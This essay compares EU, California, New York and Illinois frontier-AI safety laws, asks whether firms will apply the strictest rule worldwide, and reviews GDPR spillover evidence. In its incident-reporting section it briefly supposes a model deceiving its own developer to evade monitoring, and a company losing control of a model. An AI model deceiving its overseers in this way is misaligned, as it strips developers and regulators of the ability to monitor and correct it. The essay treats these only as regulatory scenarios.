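# When the strictest safety rule becomes a global default for frontier AI models

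## The rules in force and what "strictest" means

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for example, can write, program, analyse data and carry out long tasks on a computer. Only a few companies can afford to build such models. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois each passed a law on their safety. The laws overlap a good deal, but they differ in which companies they cover, what those companies must do and how quickly.

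A company that offers the same model in all four places can keep separate practices for each. If it is cheaper than running several systems, the company can instead follow the most demanding rule everywhere, including in countries with no AI law. When companies generally do this, the result is a strictest-rule default.

One view is that such a default would make frontier models safer everywhere, because a company that must test its model thoroughly for one market has tested it for all of them, and people in unregulated countries benefit too. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's rulebook hoped for something like this. Their statement, which opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the rulebook, calls it "a starting point for global standards". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was more guarded, writing that the rulebook's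 norms may shape global expectations.

The rival view is that a demanding rule mainly focuses attention on the risks it names. Developers have limited safety staff, testing time and executive patience, so if one law's list of risks becomes the global default, a danger missing from it may be neglected in every market at once. Under a patchwork of rules, another regulator might have caught it. Both views can be right about different provisions, so much depends on what the provisions are.

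### Which models, which harms, which document

All four laws use training compute to define which models they cover, because capability is hard to measure before a model exists. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and the American states' threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26.

The American laws address what they call catastrophic risk. The text of California's SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. New York and Illinois use almost the same wording. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the law would probably not cover a model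 that helped ten thousand fraudsters steal $200,000 each, even though the losses would total $2 billion.

The EU's term is systemic risk, and its definition sets no minimum number of casualties. Under the Code's appendix, a risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The risk may be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

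All four regimes center on a safety framework, a company's written account of how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. Companies came up with the idea, and the laws later made it mandatory. In the preamble to SB 53, California's legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily, but that not all of the documents were consistent or sufficient.

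### The four regimes

In the EU, the AI Act sets the obligations. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text, consolidated July 2026), regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) gives the details, and signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Meta declined and must show compliance by other adequate means. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office, the Commission body in charge, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before the duties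 began have until August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The EU delayed other parts of the AI Act in 2026, but the National Law Review reports that these dates did not change.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has two tiers. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its own models internally.

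New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewrite brought it very close to California's law. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one "core regulatory template". As of December 2026, the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force; both take effect on 1 January 2027.

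The entries below are based on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), SB 53, Article 51 and the Code.

| | EU AI Act with the Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Presumption above 10^25 operations; Commission can designate smaller models | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
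| **Annual revenue** | No threshold | Above $500 million for the main duties | Above $500 million for the main duties | Above $500 million for the main duties |
| **Main duties** | Safety framework; full risk assessment and report to the AI Office before release; security measures; release only if the company finds the risk acceptable | Published framework; public report with each release; summaries of internal-use risk every three months | As California, but the framework must go into detail; disclosure statement every two years | As California; disclosure statement every year |
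| **Incident reports** | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| **Independent audit** | No annual compliance audit; outside experts evaluate new models, with exceptions | None required | None required | Every year |
| **Dates** | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

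### Why no single law is the strictest

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison that runs to June 2026, concluded that no American state law covers as many models, or as broad a range of risks and harms, as the EU's rules do. The difference in compute thresholds accounts for much of this. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counted only a handful of models above 10^26 operations and cited a projection of about 30 by 2027. The Code's chairs expected hundreds of models to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 within a few years. They had drafted the Code assuming it would bind some 5 to 15 companies, and they urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one.

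However, the EU's Act may not cover a model that a company keeps in its own laboratory. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Signatories to the Code are still expected to assess risk throughout the development of models they mean to release. The state laws apply once training begins, and they also require summaries of internal-use risk every three months, for which the Code has no equivalent. New York and Illinois copied this duty from California, though it is often described as unique to that state, and slightly tightened it. A Californian developer can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state, while in New York and Illinois the agency has to agree.

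Incident reporting is harder to rank. Seventy-two hours looks stricter than 15 days, and between New York and California it is. Against the Code, the answer depends on what has happened:

- Thieves copy a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, and nobody is hurt. A signatory of the Code must tell the AI Office within five days. No state requires a report on that ground, because there the theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.
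- A company loses control of a model and one person dies. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours, the Code within ten days and California within 15.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside any test and in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, but does no damage. All three states require a report. None of the Code's four deadlines applies unless some harm or security breach follows.
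- A model's actions seriously and irreversibly disrupt a power grid. The Code allows two days, less than any state's ordinary deadline, and the states require a report only if the event also meets their much narrower definition of an incident.

The reporting periods also start at different times. New York's and Illinois's can start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the Code's starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

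Only Illinois requires an annual independent audit. According to CSIS, legislators in California and New York considered a similar duty and dropped it. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed the required procedures, rather than testing the model. The Code requires signatories, in most cases, to bring in outside evaluators to test a new model. It is not obvious which requirement is the heavier burden, and a company could pass one and do badly on the other.

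The state laws make more information available to the public than the Code does, but less to regulators. The states require large developers to publish their frameworks, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the unredacted framework and a long report on each model, but the public gets only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

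The Code and the state laws differ most on when a developer may release a model. A signatory of the Code may release a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise it must hold the model back or add protections and assess it again. The state laws contain no such general bar. They require a large developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments before deployment and to follow that description, so it is bound to hold a model back only if it has written that commitment itself. This difference is the strongest reason for calling the Code the strictest of the four, but it is weaker than it sounds because the signatory also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the AI Office's view of whether they are justified.

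### One practice for every market

Suppose that in 2028, when all four regimes apply in full, a company with $2 billion in revenue sells two models in Europe and the United States. It trained the larger with 3 × 10^26 operations and the smaller with 4 × 10^25. It wants a single practice that satisfies every law, so it follows the strictest version of each requirement.

The scope comes from the EU, so the company applies all of these rules to its smaller model everywhere, even though no American state covers that model. The company must publish a framework that contains everything the Code requires, including measurable risk tiers and an estimate of when its models will reach the next tier, in the detail New York requires. Before each release, staff complete the Code's risk assessment, send a report to the AI Office and publish a transparency report, with the risk summaries in a machine-readable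 format as Illinois requires. Every three months they summarise internal-use risk for three state agencies. The company also undergoes an annual audit under Illinois law. The incident team follows a merged schedule of deadlines, including 24 hours, two days, 72 hours and five days, and reports anything on either the European or the American list.

No legislature designed this package, and its parts affect one another. Each state makes a large developer's published framework binding on it. If the company uses one document worldwide, California's attorney general could enforce a commitment written to satisfy the AI Office, and the Illinois auditor could check it, at least where it concerns catastrophic risk. Cautious lawyers might split the document in two or promise less in it, and either would undo part of what the company gained by choosing the strictest requirements. Some of the package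 also cannot apply everywhere. A report to the AI Office has no recipient in Brazil or Japan, so only the work behind the report reaches those countries: the tests, the security measures and any decision to hold a model back.

The enacted laws do little to help the company merge the rules. California and New York may accept a federal standard for incident reporting in place of their own, and Illinois must accept a federal regime that includes equivalent audits, but none of the three recognises compliance with the Code. Unlike SB 315, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly had a clause under which a developer that had written a substantially similar safety protocol could meet one of the bill's requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's safety and security rules.

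## Why a company applies one jurisdiction's rule everywhere

A company that sells in both Europe and the United States could keep separate versions of its products and practices for different jurisdictions, which is called differentiation, instead of adopting the merged package of duties described above. Whether differentiation makes financial sense depends on how its costs compare with those of uniformity. Scholars developed most of this theory by studying cars, chemicals and food before anyone applied it to AI.

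### Races to the bottom and to the top

Critics of free trade have long expected it to weaken regulation. They argue that factory owners who face expensive pollution rules will move to countries with cheaper ones, and that governments will loosen their rules to win back the jobs. This prediction is usually called the race to the bottom. In AI, it would mean governments competing for laboratories by promising them light regulation.

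In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described a movement toward stricter rules, which he called the California effect. California has a large market and voters who favour strict environmental and consumer rules. A manufacturer must meet the state's standard to sell there. Once it has designed a product that does, making that product for the whole country may be cheaper than running two production lines.

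The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended the argument to the world economy in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), and developed it further in a 2020 book of the same name. She argued that the EU sets rules for much of global commerce without needing treaties or other countries' cooperation, because companies find it in their interest to follow EU rules abroad. This is de facto spread. De jure spread occurs when other governments enact rules modelled on the EU's. Often they don't, and much international business follows EU rules in countries that have kept their own, laxer laws.

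Vogel's idea explained why strict rules sometimes spread, but not when to expect it. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, set out five conditions, all of which she considered necessary:

- The jurisdiction has a large market. What matters is how much a company sells there compared with everywhere else. American carmakers exported very few cars from the United States to the EU, so an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in vehicles had little effect on the cars they built at home. Japanese and Korean carmakers had a strong presence in the European market and adjusted.
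- It has regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish or exclude companies that break them.
- Its politicians are willing to set strict standards. Until the 1980s, European companies often had to adjust to American consumer and environmental rules. Since then the EU's have usually been stricter, and the traffic has mostly gone the other way.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
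- Companies cannot easily split the product or practice between markets.

Mobility largely determines whether to expect a race to the top or a race to the bottom. If the EU taxed financial transactions heavily, traders could move to another financial centre, and a shipowner who dislikes one country's rules can sail under another's flag. Consumers stay where they are, so a company that leaves a market to avoid a product standard loses its sales there. Bradford noted that businesses had not moved to pollution havens on a large scale, as some had feared they would, though she accepted that there were exceptions. Scholars disagree about some cases, including whether Sarbanes-Oxley, the strict American corporate governance law that followed the Enron scandal, raised standards worldwide or drove foreign companies to list their shares outside the United States.

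A frontier developer cannot escape a rule on models offered to Europeans by moving its offices out of Europe. It can move its research more easily. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied Bradford's theory to the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which did not yet contain rules for frontier models. They expected that research would probably leave the EU if the Act regulated it directly. By the same reasoning, a rule on internal use of models would be easier to escape if it depended on the laboratory's location.

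### When a product is hard to split

Bradford (2021) said in an interview in *The European Union in a globalised world* that the difficulty of making different versions of a product for different markets explains more than any other condition in her theory. The other four conditions explain why a company obeys the EU's rules in the EU, but not why it would follow them in Brazil.

The obstacle to following different rules in different markets is sometimes legal. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, although both companies were American and the American authorities had cleared the deal. The two could not merge in one market and stay separate in another, so the EU's decision stopped the merger everywhere. In other cases the obstacle is technical, as when Google had difficulty isolating the data it collected in Europe. Most often the obstacle is cost. An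 American farmer could grow genetically modified crops for the home market and conventional ones for Europe, but would need separate fields, equipment and containers to keep them apart from planting to shipping. Some farmers instead grow only varieties the EU has approved.

Reputation can have the same effect. In the interview, Bradford said that some companies can't risk signaling that they take less care of other customers than of Europeans.

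Companies can easily vary many products and policies by market. Film distributors put region codes on DVDs so that they could set different prices and release dates, and a multinational can give its European staff longer holidays than its American staff. Products that are hard to vary now may become easier to vary, because a company that finds a uniform rule expensive has a reason to invent ways of separating its markets. Bradford expected that technology companies might eventually do this with data they could not yet separate.

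She also considered what happens when regulators are strict on different points. Companies that cannot separate their markets may end up following a combination of rules stricter than any single regulator required. The merged package of frontier-model duties would be an example.

### The choice as two inequalities

Siegmann and Anderljung recast the theory as two business decisions: whether to stay in the strict market, and whether to offer the compliant version elsewhere. A simplified version needs four quantities, all in dollars per year:

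- *P* is the profit the company makes in the strict market before it pays for compliance.
- *C* is the cost of complying there.
- *D* is the cost of differentiation, which includes building, testing and documenting a second version.
- *L* is the profit the company loses by complying where no law requires it.

The company stays in the strict market if *P* > *C*. It applies the rule everywhere if *D* > *L*.

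Suppose a developer earns $4 billion in the strict market and compliance costs $0.3 billion. The developer stays in that market because it earns more than it spends on compliance. Separate versions would cost $0.5 billion, and following the rule everywhere would lose it $0.2 billion in other markets, so it saves $0.3 billion by offering a single version. If customers elsewhere dislike the compliant version more than expected and the loss is $0.8 billion, the company still stays in the strict market but does better with two versions. The table gives its gain in each case, compared with leaving.

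| | If *L* is $0.2 billion | If *L* is $0.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **One version everywhere** | 4 − 0.3 − 0.2 = **$3.5 billion** | 4 − 0.3 − 0.8 = $2.9 billion |
| **Two versions** | 4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = $3.2 billion | 4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = **$3.2 billion** |

The cost of compliance, *C*, does not affect the choice between offering one version and two, because a company that stays in the jurisdiction must pay it either way. A very expensive rule can therefore spread worldwide if most of the expense is a one-off, such as developing a new test. Costs that come with each additional customer belong in *L*.

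*L* can also be negative. If buyers elsewhere take compliance as a sign of quality, the company gains by complying everywhere and would do so even if a second version cost nothing to make. A company that complies alone may lose customers to a rival with a cheaper or less restricted product, but if all its rivals comply too, those customers have no such product to switch to. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected strict rules to spread more readily in industries with a few large companies. They pointed to the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech, which Google, Facebook and other large platforms implemented worldwide.

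The larger a company's market outside the strict jurisdiction, the weaker its reason to sell a single version. Much of *D* is a fixed engineering cost, while *L* tends to grow with sales. If complying costs our developer 1% of its profit elsewhere, and that profit is $20 billion, *L* is $0.2 billion. If that profit is $50 billion, the company is indifferent between one version and two, and at $80 billion it prefers two, even with the strict market unchanged. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more in 2022, which they thought large enough to create some pressure towards a single version.

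The two inequalities are a shortcut that works when the strict market is large. The company makes both decisions together, and it should stay in that market only if *P* exceeds *C* plus the smaller of *D* and *L*. If the developer earned just $0.4 billion there and the other figures stayed the same, it would satisfy both inequalities but lose $0.1 billion by staying with a single version, so it should leave.

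### Spread in parts

A law contains many requirements, and *D* and *L* differ for each one. A company can follow some requirements everywhere and others only where they are required by law.

Siegmann and Anderljung judged the cost of maintaining two versions of a model by how early in development the versions would have to split. They called an early split "early forking". A developer designs a model, collects data, trains the model on it, often trains it further for particular uses (fine-tuning), tests it and offers it through an app or other interface. If a rule affects the original training data, a company that also wants a non-compliant version may have to train a second model. That is costly, since large models are profitable partly because one training run can serve customers everywhere. If the company can comply by changing the interface, two versions cost hardly more than one. For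 example, a rule that chatbots must identify themselves as machines requires only a line of text, which the company can show only to Europeans. Tesla similarly reduced its driver-assistance features in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

Having to split a model into separate versions early in development doesn't always give companies a reason to offer just one. If a regulator required training with local data, companies would need separate models anyway, and the rule wouldn't affect the models they offer elsewhere. It was also unclear in 2022 how often fine-tuning would be enough to make an existing model compliant.

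The cost of applying a strict rule everywhere depends on whether compliance costs rise with the number of customers. A study for the European Commission estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. Once a company has the system, using it worldwide adds little cost. Human review costs more as a platform gains users, because it needs more moderators. Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, according to a 2021 report. Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that requirements on risk management, documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were among the most likely to spread. They thought outright bans were unlikely to spread, since a company can usually just withdraw the banned product from Europe.

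These forecasts concerned a draft law and mostly covered systems for uses such as hiring and medicine. The same reasoning gives mixed results when applied to the duties on frontier models.

Safety testing before release should spread almost automatically, because the company tests the model once and the results apply to that model in every country. Security against theft should also spread, because guarding only the European copies of a model's weights does little good if a thief can take the same weights from a server elsewhere. Filters that block dangerous requests are easier to vary by country. They often sit outside the model or come late in its development, so a company could loosen them wherever it thought customers would pay for fewer refusals.

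The rule on release may be the easiest to confine to one region. Suppose a signatory of the Code finds a new model's risks unacceptable and needs three months to add protections. Checking customers' locations to keep the model out of Europe during that time might cost $10 million, while delaying release everywhere might cost $1 billion in lost profit. On cost alone, the company would release the model elsewhere immediately. The provision that most distinguishes the Code from the state laws could therefore affect releases only in Europe.

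The calculation leaves out what the company learns by assessing the risk. Siegmann and Anderljung suggested that a risk assessment done for the EU could uncover a fault that the company then feels compelled to fix everywhere, especially if an American court might later ask why it had not. They also noted that some companies might separate their products and risk teams so that a finding in Europe would not apply elsewhere. That would be hard for a frontier developer that offers the same model inside and outside Europe. It could still release the model outside Europe, but it would have a written record of having judged the risk unacceptable.

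### How governments come to adopt the rule

Siegmann and Anderljung described four channels of de jure spread.

Governments may copy a rule because they think it will serve their own aims, whether or not they have evidence that it works. This is the blueprint channel, which the two authors expected to matter most for AI. It favours whoever regulates first, because later lawmakers can start from the existing text. The authors cited China's 2021 personal information law, which gives people protections against companies similar to those in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

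In the multilateral channel, the EU promotes its approach through negotiations and international bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Conditionality is more forceful, because the EU offers trade or other benefits only to countries whose rules are close enough to its own. The GDPR, for instance, lets companies send personal data more freely to countries whose protections the EU considers adequate. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that the draft AI Act would have much influence of this kind.

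The remaining channel starts with de facto spread. A company that already follows a strict rule at home and abroad wants its domestic rivals bound by it too, so it lobbies its own government to adopt the rule. This is plausible, and Siegmann and Anderljung described it as common for American and Californian rules, but they found only one clear case involving the EU. European companies subject to an EU environmental management scheme joined with green groups to promote it, and the ISO adopted a standard based on it in 1996. The heads of Apple, Microsoft and Google's parent company have called for an American equivalent of the GDPR, but it was hard to tell how much their companies actually lobbied for one.

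Similar laws are weak evidence of copying, because two governments facing the same problem may independently reach the same answer, even if one acted first.

De jure spread also changes the company's calculation. The developer in the earlier example would lose $0.8 billion by complying everywhere, so it keeps two versions. If a country that accounts for half of that loss enacts the same rule, complying there becomes mandatory and *L* drops to $0.4 billion. That is less than the $0.5 billion cost of keeping two versions, so the company switches to a single version, which people in countries without the law also get. If a country instead enacts a law that conflicts with the original, the company must keep separate versions, so it saves little by offering the stricter one where it has a choice.

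### What the theory leaves out

Every quantity in the two inequalities is money the company gains or loses, so neither inequality measures the harm that a rule prevents. Bradford called her article descriptive and did not discuss whether strict standards are efficient or desirable. In her theory, the strictest rule is the one that demands the most of companies, which may not be the one that protects people best.

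The theory predicts that two testing requirements will spread equally far if they cost the same, are equally hard to confine to one market and lose the company the same sales. This holds even if one tests for a danger that could kill thousands of people and the other for a danger that experts have since ruled out. If the useful test also leads the company to restrict its model in ways customers dislike, the theory predicts that the useless one will spread further.

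Lawmakers' expectation of influence abroad is therefore a poor substitute for checking that a rule works. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, warned in *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* that EU lawmakers had become over-confident in their global influence and were neglecting good regulatory practice. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the design of the EU's rules mattered globally because the rules might spread worldwide, and urged particular care that they address the actual risks from AI and can adapt as it becomes more powerful.

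## Data protection: what spread from the GDPR and what it changed

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is the usual example of a rule that spread worldwide. It took effect on 25 May 2018, and emails about new privacy policies reached people far outside Europe. Researchers have since tested how far its influence went.

Saying that the GDPR "went global" can mean that other governments copied the law, that companies changed how they treat people outside the EU, or that people ended up with more privacy. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a country can copy the law and never enforce it, and a company can rewrite its privacy policy and go on collecting the same data.

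### What the law requires

The GDPR covers almost anything an organisation does with personal data, including the identifiers in cookies, the small files that websites leave in a visitor's browser so that they or an advertising company can recognise it later. An organisation needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data. Regulators consider consent the most suitable ground for websites that track visitors, according to *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022). Visitors must actively opt in, and the consent request must say why the data will be used and name every outside company that will process it.

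Organisations must also limit the data they process, protect it and report breaches. People gain rights to see their data, correct it, erase it, move it elsewhere and object to its use.

EU law had required consent for cookies since 2009, but the maximum fine for a privacy violation was only €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the country (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022, *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*). The GDPR raised the maximum to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so a company with €50 billion in revenue could be fined up to €2 billion. A website can also share liability for what its outside suppliers do with visitors' data.

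The GDPR applies to organisations in the EU wherever their users are, and to organisations elsewhere if they target or monitor people in the EU. It does not apply when an American website deals with an American visitor, so researchers have looked for de facto spread in those cases.

### Which governments copied it

Johnson and colleagues named Brazil, Japan, South Korea and several American states as places where the GDPR had served as a model. Laws influenced by the GDPR still differ from it. Switzerland brought its law closer to the GDPR in 2023 and gives people the same rights, but doesn't require companies to mention those rights in their privacy policies. California's Consumer Privacy Act includes rights to access, move and delete data that resemble the European ones, but it lets companies track people until they opt out, whereas companies in Europe are supposed to get consent first.

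It is unclear how much of this the EU caused. California enacted its law a month after the GDPR took effect. Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran (2021), in *Catalyzing Privacy Law*, described the state as an unexpected contender to lead privacy regulation. They thought the GDPR had influenced companies operating in the United States much more than it had influenced American legislatures. Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, studied the EU's talks with foreign governments over whether their privacy laws are adequate to allow freer data transfers, and found them more collaborative than the image of the EU dictating terms suggests.

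Governments can also recommend a similar law without asking what the original achieved. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission called for federal privacy legislation, much like the GDPR, to cover social media and streaming platforms. Dubé, Bergemann and colleagues (2024) pointed out in their review, *Frontiers*, that the agency had not discussed the possible harms of its proposals or any evidence that past regulation had brought benefits.

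### What American websites promised Americans

Google and Facebook both announced new privacy policies in spring 2018 and applied them worldwide. Many people took this as proof that companies find it too expensive to treat Europeans and Americans differently. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) tested whether other companies had done the same. It tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites about once a week from November 2017 to October 2019. Of the sites, 357 were popular American ones with no EU-based operator, and the other 336 were for users in Germany or Britain, both then in the EU.

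Half of the American policies gained at least 10% new text between April and July 2018, compared with about 6% of them over the previous winter. But the new text did not always add rights. For 246 of the sites, Frankenreiter used hand-coded scores for how many of nine GDPR requirements each policy met. The average for European sites rose from 1.6 in April 2018 to 6.1 in October. In October, American sites met an average of 3.0 requirements for European visitors and 1.2 for American visitors. Only 10 of the 150 American sites in this sample met more than half of the requirements for American visitors.

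Companies treated users in Europe differently from users elsewhere in several ways. Amazon rewrote its privacy policy on its European sites and left the American one unchanged. Pinterest showed everyone the same text, which reserved certain rights for users in Europe. Airbnb told all its users in April 2018 that they could have their data erased, but by January 2019 it offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

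*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) seems to contradict this. It compared the wording of companies' privacy policies before and after the GDPR, and found that 75% of the companies in its sample used the same policy for their American and European websites. The sample had 177 companies, according to *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview with Marotta-Wurgler and Davis.

The 75% figure is easy to misread, because a policy like Pinterest's would look the same on both sides of the Atlantic yet gave Americans fewer rights. A shared policy can also be weak. Davis said in the interview that many American policies still fell short of the GDPR and that compliance was imperfect even in the EU. The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both found protections that no American law required. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found them especially at companies with offices in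 the EU, while 44 of the 150 American sites Frankenreiter studied improved their terms for Americans and 10 made them worse.

Counting websites also understates how many people a change reaches. Four of the five largest online services in Frankenreiter's study adopted worldwide policies they described as GDPR-compliant, and a large share of Americans use those services. However, a worldwide policy did not guarantee equal treatment. Facebook said in April 2018 that it would use facial recognition only for people who had turned it on. Europeans had to opt in, but according to a later US government complaint, Facebook had turned the feature on automatically for many Americans.

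### Why some companies extended the rules

Frankenreiter reasoned that if companies adopted worldwide policies to avoid the cost of separate systems, those policies should be most common at companies with a large share of European users and at small companies, which have fewer sales over which to spread that fixed cost. He checked this on the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies for at least some users. The share of European visitors made no clear difference, and larger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike, the opposite of what he expected if cost was the reason.

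Frankenreiter's model put the chance of a uniform privacy policy at about 24% for an online shop with 22 million monthly visits and 10% European users. With 113 million visits, the chance was 40%. For a dating or adult site with 22 million visits, it was 81%. Such sites probably don't find it unusually hard to tell Europeans from Americans, but they do depend on customers trusting them with secrets. Frankenreiter concluded that customer demand mattered more than the cost of maintaining separate policies, and suggested that the largest companies may also have wanted to persuade American politicians that a new law was unnecessary.

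Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that companies extended the cheaper protections more often than the expensive ones, which they considered consistent with the cost explanation. But the best predictor of spread was whether a company had a physical presence in the EU. They found no support for the idea that companies extended protections because they feared EU penalties. They suspected that lawyers and privacy staff in the European office passed on their norms and expertise to American colleagues.

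Seventy websites are too few to establish the cause. Large sites are presumably also more likely to have European offices, so the apparent effect of size in one study could partly be the effect of offices in the other. The cause affects how long the protection lasts. A company that treats everyone alike for the sake of its reputation can change its mind, as Airbnb did over data deletion, but one that cannot separate its markets has to continue.

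Companies that voluntarily extend GDPR protections to Americans could give American reformers something to build on, or they could slow the adoption of similar laws. Davis said in the interview that reformers might lose momentum because companies already seem to offer the protection. He and Marotta-Wurgler were unsure which effect would be stronger.

### What websites did outside the EU

Privacy policies describe a company's practices, but outsiders cannot see most data collection. An exception is the traffic between a website and its suppliers, where researchers can record every contact. When someone opens a news page, the browser usually also contacts other companies' servers for advertisements, visitor statistics, videos or social media buttons, and each of these third parties can learn something about the visitor.

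Peukert and colleagues used a public archive of contacts with third-party domains for 110,706 websites, from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. They grouped the sites by where their owners and audiences were, and estimated how much the number of third-party domains fell immediately after 25 May 2018.

| Website's owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in third-party domains | Change in those that set cookies |
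|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The fall in the last row is the best evidence that the GDPR changed what companies did beyond its legal reach, but it was small and temporary. The average site in that group contacted about 15 third-party domains, so a 2.2% fall means roughly one fewer domain for every three sites. By mid-November 2018, these sites were contacting more third parties than before the GDPR. Their use of third-party cookies had returned to its earlier level by October, whereas cookie use stayed lower in the three groups that the law covered. Cookie use then dropped again in all four groups at about the time that Apple and Mozilla released browsers that blocked tracking cookies.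 Peukert and colleagues thought the new browsers might be the reason. If so, two browser makers, rather than the law, caused this later drop outside the EU.

Some of the sites in the last row may have believed that the GDPR applied to them. Peukert and colleagues had to infer each site's audience from its web address, language and traffic rankings, and they noted that companies outside the EU were unsure at the time who was covered. A site that cut back because it misread the law, or feared that others would read it broadly, does not quite fit the effect Bradford described.

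Peukert and colleagues reached a different verdict on the Brussels effect from Frankenreiter partly because they measured trackers on websites, while he measured privacy policies. A company can limit a legal right to Europeans by adding a sentence to its policy, but it must serve two versions of a page to load fewer trackers only for Europeans. Frankenreiter acknowledged that his method would miss changes in tracking.

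### Inside the EU

Throughout 2018, Johnson and colleagues visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that made them appear to be in France, so that they would see what a European visitor saw. One week after the GDPR took effect, the number of links between websites and their outside suppliers had fallen by 15%, but by the end of the year it had returned to its earlier level. Links to advertising suppliers fell by 24% and were still down 6% in December.

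The GDPR may have had a lasting effect despite the rebound. Websites had been adding suppliers for more than a decade, so the number might have risen further without the law. Nobody can say how much further, because the law covers so much of the web that there is no good comparison group.

Weak enforcement probably contributed. The European Commission acknowledged that enforcement was inadequate, and 21 of 30 national data protection authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technical resources they needed. Authorities repeatedly criticised websites' tracking practices but fined no one for them until December 2020. Advertisements sell for about half as much without cookie identifiers, and Johnson and colleagues judged that strict compliance would be expensive for this industry even compared with the maximum fines.

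Websites quickly adopted the visible parts of the law. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) examined 6,759 sites popular in the EU's 28 member states. After the GDPR, more of them had privacy policies, and more of those policies explained users' rights. Many sites also asked for consent, but often in a way that did not meet the law's standard. According to research that Johnson and colleagues cite, most websites that asked offered one button marked "OK" and another marked "More Options", so refusing took more effort than accepting, although the law requires an opt-in. Some sites placed cookies and contacted suppliers before the visitor had answered.

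When people refuse to share their data, companies lose less than one might expect. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) cites studies by Aridor and colleagues and others, which found that companies could observe fewer customers after the GDPR, but that the customers they could still observe became more valuable, offsetting the loss.

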